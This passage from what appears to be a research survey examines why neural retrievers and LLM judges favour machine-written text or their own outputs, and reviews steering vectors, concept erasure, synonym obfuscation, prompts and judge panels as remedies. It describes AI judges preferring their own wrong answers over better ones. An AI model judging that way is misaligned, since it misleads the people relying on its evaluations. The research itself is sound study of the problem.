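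The study says that training on MS MARCO consistently shifts retrievers toward machine-written text, which slightly overstates the results. After this training, seven of eight combinations of retriever and dataset favoured machine text in the top result, but three of the eight had favoured it more strongly before.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for why MS MARCO has this effect. The passages that annotators marked as relevant have lower perplexity and slightly more specific vocabulary than the rest of the collection. Machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to reward these features will also favour machine text. Perplexity has at most a small effect, since its correlation with retrieval scores was only −0.02 to −0.03 over 57.6 million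 query-document pairs.

The retriever favors traits that machine-written passages tend to have, which doesn't require it to represent authorship. Huang and colleagues also found that, in the retriever's vectors, the average direction from irrelevant to relevant passages aligns with the average direction from human-written to machine-written passages. LLM judges could plausibly acquire a similar preference if human raters reward traits that assistants' writing happens to have, but the retrieval experiments don't test this.

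Huang and colleagues then removed the human-to-machine direction from the document vectors, and the bias fell. This is the closest published experiment to the one that would settle the question for judges. But the result follows largely from how the direction was chosen. A retriever's score is the dot product of the query and document vectors, so for any query, the average score gap between machine and human versions is the dot product of the query vector and the average difference between the versions' vectors. Removing that difference makes the average gap zero on the texts used to compute the difference, whether the direction represents authorship, fluency or vocabulary.

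### An experiment that could decide

An LLM judge offers a better test, because it computes its score in many further steps after reading the text. Researchers could therefore find the authorship direction without using the scores and then check whether the scores depend on it. The experiment would have five steps:

1. **Find an authorship direction from reading alone.** Record activations at the text's own positions, with a prompt that doesn't mention authorship. Use many genres and generators, and include human texts in an assistant's style and machine-written texts without it.
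2. **Find directions for style, predictability and quality** in the same layers. Subtract from the authorship direction any part that lies along them, and call the remainder, scaled to length 1, v.
3. **Have the judge score new pairs of texts** with the same content, one human and one machine-written, that people rate as equally good.
4. **Remove the authorship signal during scoring.** At every text position, set the activation's value along v to its average over all texts, m:

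   h′ = h − (v · h − m) v

5. **Repeat step 4 with the other directions,** and with many random ones that change the activations by the same amount.

Suppose that the machine's version normally scores 0.5 points higher. In the ideal case, this is the gap that would remain:

| Source of the gap | Authorship removed | Style and predictability removed | Quality removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
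| Recognition | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Liked traits or predictability | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A real difference in quality | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first row has a range because a judge may use style to recognise the author, so removing style early could also prevent recognition. Researchers would need to check that the judge still ranks good texts above bad ones, since an intervention that makes all scores alike would close the gap too.

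Comparing against one random direction is not enough. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. The layer at which authorship is removed also matters. *Beyond Scores* (2026) traced how changes to a summary affect the rating given by a judge model called Themis, and found that the information enters the last position at layers 13 to 15. Removing authorship from the text positions after those layers would probably be too late to affect the rating.

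Existing studies of language models have each used part of this design. Laubrock compared an authorship direction with 100 control directions, but took it from the position of the answer and measured answers about authorship instead of quality scores. Xu and colleagues steered quality scores, but used directions for stated cues. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) reduced self-preference with a vector built from biased and unbiased verdicts, but such a vector can change a verdict without isolating recognition.

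A negative result would need careful interpretation. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of choosing a steering direction, and none consistently changed whether the model's answers were right, although a probe could predict whether they were. A judge might likewise represent authorship along several directions and be unaffected by the loss of one. Researchers should therefore confirm that, after the removal, a new probe can no longer detect authorship and the judge is worse at identifying it when asked. Step 2 may also leave nothing usable once they have subtracted style, predictability and quality. In that case the judge would have no separate linear signal for authorship in those layers, and the recognition route would be much less plausible.

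## Can source sensitivity be removed without harming quality assessment?

No study has shown a reliable way to remove source sensitivity without harming quality assessment. The strongest interventions reverse most of a judge's biased verdicts but also many of its sound ones, and milder interventions usually leave more than half of the bias in place. Almost all of this research concerns self-preference, in which a judge favours its own output over other machine-written text. It is still unknown whether any intervention would stop a judge from favouring machine-written text over equally good human text.

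### Two measures of success

Evaluating a remedy for source sensitivity requires measuring both the share of biased verdicts it corrects and the share of sound verdicts it keeps, because either is easy to maximise alone. A judge that always votes against its own text has no unjustified self-preference, and a remedy that does nothing keeps every sound verdict.

It also helps to separate correct verdicts that favor the judge's own text (justified self-preference) from correct verdicts that favor a rival's. A remedy that simply pushes the judge away from its own text harms only the first kind, so an average over both would hide much of the harm.

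Whether a remedy is worth using depends on how common the bias is. Suppose it corrects 90 percent of biased verdicts and keeps 90 percent of right ones. If 20 of 100 verdicts are biased, it corrects 18 and spoils 8, so the number of right verdicts rises from 80 to 90. If only 5 are biased, it corrects 4.5 on average and spoils 9.5, so the number falls from 95 to 90.

### Steering a judge away from its own summaries

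*Breaking the Mirror* uses both measures, under the names "effectiveness" and "stability". Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 each summarised 1,000 news articles in one sentence, and Llama then chose the better summary in each pair. The majority vote of three models from other families (Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) served as the reference verdict. Llama's preference for its own summary counts as unjustified if the majority chose GPT-3.5's. To limit position bias, the researchers showed each pair in both orders and dropped pairs where the order changed the verdict.

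They built steering vectors in two ways. The contrastive vector is a difference of means, taken over the last ten token positions:

v = mean(h, unbiased verdicts) − mean(h, biased verdicts)

For the second vector, an optimiser adjusted v in small steps to minimise

−log P(rival's summary) − log(1 − P(own summary))

on prompts where Llama had made an unjustified choice with high confidence. Both terms fall as v makes a vote for the rival more likely. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned Llama with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another, here the reference verdict to its opposite. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that each remedy changed. An ideal remedy would score 100, 0 and 0.

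| Remedy | Unjustified self-preference | Justified self-preference | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive vector, authorship hidden | 97 | 87 | 23 |
| Contrastive vector, authorship labelled | 97 | 93 | 20 |
| Optimised vector, authorship hidden | 97 | 47 | 50 |
| DPO | 49 | 11 | 8 |

Suppose a hypothetical set of 100 verdicts contains 20 unjustified self-preferences, 50 justified ones and 30 correct votes for the rival. At these rates, with authorship hidden, the contrastive vector would correct 19 verdicts and spoil 50, leaving 49 right instead of 80. DPO would correct 10 and spoil 8, leaving 82 right. Even that small gain may be overstated, because the researchers describe the training data as "all examples" of the three kinds of verdict, which suggests that they trained and tested on the same pairs.

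### Does the vector remove bias?

The contrastive vector seems mostly to push Llama away from its own text. It changed nearly as many justified votes for Llama's summary as unjustified ones, so its effect depended mainly on which summary Llama had voted for. The way the researchers built the vector could explain this. All the biased verdicts are votes for Llama's own summary. If many of the unbiased ones are votes for GPT-3.5's, the difference of means between the two groups partly reflects a general tendency to vote for the other text.

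A better contrast would use only votes for Llama's own summary and subtract the unjustified ones from the justified ones. Comparing verdicts that Llama made with equal confidence would also help, because a weak push in any direction overturns the least confident verdicts first.

A simple push against Llama's own text can't fully explain the results, because 23 percent of the correct votes for GPT-3.5 also changed. The researchers suspect that position bias still interfered. The optimised vector changed about half the sound verdicts of each kind, roughly as many as choosing at random would. It was trained only on unjustified self-preference, so nothing in its training discouraged it from changing sound verdicts, whereas DPO was trained on all three kinds.

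The push against Llama's own text is enough to explain most of the pattern. *Breaking the Mirror* suggests another possible explanation, that justified and unjustified self-preference lie along different directions or that no single direction captures them. Xu and colleagues tested reverse steering against stated cues and found a similar trade-off between undoing the bias and preserving the ranking of the answers.

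People also often agreed with the verdicts that the vectors were supposed to correct. The researchers had people check 283 of the reference verdicts. People agreed with 85 percent of them where Llama had justifiably chosen its own summary and 91 percent where it had correctly chosen GPT-3.5's, but only 44 percent where the reference judges overruled Llama. Because there were only two summaries to choose from, people sided with Llama in the other 56 percent of these supposedly biased cases.

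If the people were right, changing 97 of every 100 such verdicts would correct about 42 and make about 55 wrong. The way the cases were selected makes this kind of problem likely. When Llama and the reference judges disagree, either side can be mistaken, and it will often be the reference judges if the two summaries are about equally good.

Roytburg and colleagues, most of whom had also worked on *Breaking the Mirror*, later warned that remedies may be correcting noise in the verdicts rather than self-preference. Their baseline, which replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer, also changes which judges appear to need correction. With this baseline, Qwen2.5 72B went from third-least biased of 11 judges on programming tasks to most biased.

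### What removal does to a quality signal

Steering adds the same vector to every text. Removal takes out whatever amount each text has along a direction. With a as an authorship direction of length 1, the simplest version is the orthogonal projection

h′ = h − (a · h) a

Suppose a is (1, 0) and the judge represents quality along q = (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1. Their cosine is 0.6. Removing a from q leaves

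q − 0.6a = (0, 0.8)

so 0.8 of the quality direction's length remains. In general, a cosine of c leaves √(1 − c²). With a cosine of 0.9, only 0.44 would remain.

The effect on the scores can be larger than that. If the judge's score is q · h, a text one unit better along q scores 1 point more before the projection, but only q · (0, 0.8) = 0.64 points more after it. This means that k in the earlier formula for a judge's score falls by 36 percent. The projection also removes the bonus of 0.6 points that a text used to get for each unit along a. If all texts had exactly this pattern, stretching the scores could restore k. In practice the scores also contain noise, which stretching would enlarge too.

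Researchers call this kind of removal *concept erasure*. *LEACE* (2023) derives the version that changes the activations as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess. The paper proves that this holds exactly when both groups, here machine-written and human-written texts, have the same average activation. A linear classifier's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average activation, so if those averages match, the classifier can't give one group higher scores on average.

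For two groups, the LEACE formula simplifies to

h′ = h − [u · (h − m)] δ, with u = Σ⁻¹δ / (δ · Σ⁻¹δ)

Here m is the average activation, δ is the difference between the two groups' averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary. Orthogonal projection also moves each text's activation along δ, but it uses u = δ / (δ · δ), which does not depend on Σ.

For example, let δ be (1, 1). Within each group, suppose the first number has a variance of 9, say because of the topic, and the second varies independently with a variance of 1. LEACE then has u = (0.1, 0.9), while orthogonal projection has u = (0.5, 0.5). If a text's topic puts it at (6, 0) relative to the average, LEACE moves it to (5.4, −0.6), whereas orthogonal projection moves it to (3, −3). Both methods make the group averages equal, but LEACE disturbs the topic information much less.

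The guarantee covers only linear classifiers and the data used to fit the eraser. Human and machine texts can have the same average activations but still differ in how much those activations vary, and a judge's nonlinear later layers could use that difference. Later layers might also rebuild the concept from what remains, which is why *LEACE* includes a procedure that erases it at every layer in turn. LEACE minimises the total change to the activations, but it doesn't specifically protect the parts the judge needs to assess quality.

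### When the overlap comes from the sample

An authorship direction can overlap with quality. The overlap is real if it remains in a comparison of machine-written and human texts of equal quality. For example, the judge may represent smooth phrasing along a direction that raises its quality ratings, and machine-written text may have more smooth phrasing than human text at every level of quality. Removing all of the authorship signal would then also remove part of the quality signal.

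The overlap can also come from the sample. Suppose 80 percent of the machine-written texts are good but only 20 percent of the human ones. Machine-written texts lie 1 unit further along the first axis, and good texts lie 1.25 units further along the second, whoever wrote them. The difference between the groups' averages is then

(1, (0.8 − 0.2) × 1.25) = (1, 0.75)

The cosine between this difference and the quality axis is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6, the same as in the first example, but here the overlap is entirely an artefact of the groups' unequal shares of good texts. With equal shares, the difference would be (1, 0), and removing it would leave the quality component unchanged.

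He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give a formula that separates the two sources. Write Z for authorship (1 for machine, 0 for human), and let g be the share of good texts in the sample. Then

Cov(h, Z) = (1 − g) c₀ + g c₁ + g(1 − g)(μ₁ − μ₀)(r₁ − r₀)

The vectors c₀ and c₁ are the covariances between activations and authorship within the bad and good texts respectively, μ₀ and μ₁ are the average activations of those groups, and r₀ and r₁ are the fractions of each group that a machine wrote. The last term comes from the sample and is zero when r₀ and r₁ are equal. A researcher can therefore check for a real overlap by testing whether c₀ and c₁ point partly along the quality direction.

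Erasing authorship without accounting for quality differences between the human and machine-written texts can create a bias in the opposite direction. In the example, a fair score that gives good texts 1 point and bad texts 0 would average 0.8 for the machine-written texts and 0.2 for the human ones. Erasing authorship over the whole sample forces these averages to be equal. If the score still separates good from bad texts by 1 point within each group, every human text must gain 0.6 points relative to an equally good machine-written one. He and colleagues prove more generally that when authorship and quality are associated, erasing authorship both over the whole sample and within each quality level also erases the linear quality signal.

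The alternative from He and colleagues, TC-LEACE, removes only the differences within each level. They tested it on images, including chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether a chest tube was present. A collapsed lung appears in 88 percent of the images with a tube and 11 percent of those without. TC-LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic performance that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE, and the extra information about the tube stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's result.

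In principle, the method should work on judges too, but nobody appears to have tried it. Fitting the eraser would require quality labels for the texts, so the problem of who decides what is good would remain.

### Hiding the author by changing the words

Another approach changes the text instead of the judge. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) had models answer multiple-choice questions about passages of about 4,200 words and explain their choices. Each model then judged its own answer against another model's. Mahbub and Feng kept the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct and the judge's verdict did not depend on the order of the answers.

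When a judge's own answer was wrong, its preference for that answer correlated at 0.63 with its claim to have written it. Mahbub and Feng therefore had a separate model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, such that the judge might no longer recognise it. This table shows the results for four of the nine judges, in percent, before and after the replacement. The last column gives the change in accuracy over all pairs, in percentage points:

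| Judge | Accuracy when its own answer was wrong | Recognition of its own answer | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8 → 33.5 | 8.3 → 7.1 | −0.26 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8 → 32.2 | 67.0 → 65.9 | +2.34 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3 → 31.4 | 76.2 → 72.9 | +2.33 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6 → 63.9 | 46.2 → 42.8 | +0.05 |

The replacement corrected few biased verdicts. Mistral Small's error rate on these pairs fell from 73.2 to 66.5 percent, a net correction of about 9 percent of its biased verdicts. The net correction for the other three judges was between 4 and 9 percent. The replacement left most sound verdicts unchanged. Overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, which had shown particularly strong self-preference.

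Lower quality probably doesn't explain the effect of the synonym swaps. Thirty annotators compared 500 answers with their altered versions and showed no preference, and the same changes affected judges more in their own answers than in other models' answers. Whether recognition explains the effect is less clear. Mistral Small identified its own answer only 8 percent of the time, so it usually mistook the rival's answer for its own, yet it voted for its own wrong answers in 73 percent of cases. Two unexpected synonyms also make a text less predictable to the model that wrote it, which could lower the score without recognition.

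Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove all differences in style by having the judge rewrite the rival's answer in its own words. Recognition and harmful self-preference both increased. They conclude that once the style is the same, judges favor the answer whose content matches their own judgment. A judge that rates option B as correct will choose the answer arguing for B, and may also identify that answer as its own.

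Hiding authorship can't correct a judge's vote when the judge is wrong about the question itself. Mahbub and Feng note that removing self-preference completely would require separating a judge's verdicts from its beliefs about what is correct, and a judge without such beliefs would be of little use. Roytburg and colleagues' baseline supports this reading for the smaller judges on the same benchmark. With that baseline, apparent self-preference fell from 33.5 percent to −7.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 30.0 percent to −6.5 points for Qwen2.5 7B. Only the larger Llama 4 Scout's stayed positive, at 6.5 points.

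Mahbub and Feng also restyled computer programs without changing what the programs did. In cases where Llama 3.3 70B's own program was wrong and GPT-3.5's was right, Llama's accuracy as a judge rose from 22.7 to 54.5 percent after the restyling. These percentages fit 5 and 12 cases out of 22, so the samples were probably small. Recognition hardly changed (13.6 percent before and 14.3 after), which is another reason to doubt that recognition explains the improvement.

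### Prompts, reasoning, criteria and panels

Most remedies for newer judges change the prompt, the procedure or the training. No published study appears to have steered or erased self-preference in the activations of a 2026 model. The table compares the remedies for which both measures are available in some form:

| Remedy | Judges | Bias | Sound verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Llama 3.1 8B | 49% of biased verdicts corrected | 89% and 92% kept |
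| Warning in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | None corrected | Probably 88% to 100% kept |
| Two words replaced | The four in the table above | About 4% to 9% corrected | Overall accuracy −0.3 to +2.3 points |
| A separate choice on each of five criteria | Four with strong self-preference | 31.5% less on average | About the same accuracy on clear-cut pairs |

*Breaking the Mirror* tested a prompt that warned Llama that evaluators tend to prefer their own outputs, but told it to still choose its own summary if that was objectively better. The warning corrected none of the biased verdicts. The published table also appears to say that the warning changed 100 percent of the justified self-preferences and 88 percent of the correct votes for GPT-3.5. A warning is very unlikely to overturn every justified self-preference and none of the biased ones, so the 100 and 88 percent are probably the shares that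 stayed the same. The figures for the optimised vector with authorship labels (23, 78 and 83 percent) raise the same doubt.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) proposes having the judge check its first verdict for bias and then reconsider it. The study measures accuracy on examples with an added bias. This covers the first measure of success, but a judge that overcorrects on ordinary examples could still score well.

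Hiding who wrote a text helps only against bias from stated authorship. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Revealing who had written the answers reduced this bias by only about 8 percent. Removing the scoring rubric did not weaken it.

Chen and colleagues found that even short reasoning before the verdict reduced judges' preference for their own wrong answers, and that long reasoning reduced it further, more so in mathematics and programming than on factual questions. However, they tested long reasoning on different models, which DeepSeek had trained to reason, so the training may account for part of the benefit. Reasoning also makes a judge better at solving the problem, so it would choose fewer wrong answers whether or not it favours its own. This would fit the inconsistent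 benefit that Roytburg and colleagues found with their baseline.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had 20 judges choose between answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated almost equally good. It measured how often a judge chose its own answer whichever answer was shown first, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer by another model under the same condition. The difference was 0.74 − 0.43 = 0.31 for Meituan's LongCat-Flash and 0.19 − 0.42 = −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A remedy that pushes every judge away from its own text would therefore increase Sonnet's bias against its own answers.

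Yang and colleagues tried to reduce self-preference in four judges that showed it strongly. Each judge chose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of the five choices decided the result. Self-preference fell by 31.5 percent on average, but it fell by 70 percent for LongCat-Flash, so it must have fallen by only about 10 to 19 percent for the other three, depending on how the average was calculated. Asking judges to reason before choosing sometimes raised self-preference slightly.

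Yang and colleagues report that the judges remained about as good as before at telling better answers from worse ones. They tested each judge on 100 pairs of answers whose ratings differed by at least 2.5 points out of 10. Such pairs are easy to judge, and a sample this small could miss a drop in accuracy of several percentage points. A judge could therefore have become worse at close comparisons, where bias matters most, without this showing in the test.

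*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) trained judges with information about known biases. The training reduced several common biases and preserved accuracy, but the paper calls the problem "far from solved".

Mahbub and Feng recommend a majority vote among a panel of judges but don't test it. In theory it works well against self-preference, because the other judges can outvote the one that wrote the text. Suppose one judge wrongly chooses its own text in 60 percent of pairs, two others each get 20 percent of the same pairs wrong, and all three judges' errors are independent. The panel is wrong if both of the others are wrong (4 percent), or if exactly one of them is wrong and the biased judge is too (32 percent × 0.6 = 19 percent). Its error rate is therefore 23 percent, compared with 60 percent for the biased judge alone.

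*Breaking the Mirror* used such a panel as its reference judges, and people agreed with about 80 percent of the panel's verdicts overall. But when the panel disagreed with Llama, people agreed with Llama slightly more often than with the panel. Excluding a judge from comparisons that involve its own text is an easier precaution, which Mahbub and Feng also recommend.

Neither precaution helps when all the judges share a bias. In Laurito and colleagues' experiment, all five models preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human ones, although people mostly did not. If five such judges voted independently and each chose the machine's text 85 percent of the time, their majority would choose it 97 percent of the time, so the panel would favor machine-written text more than any single judge did.
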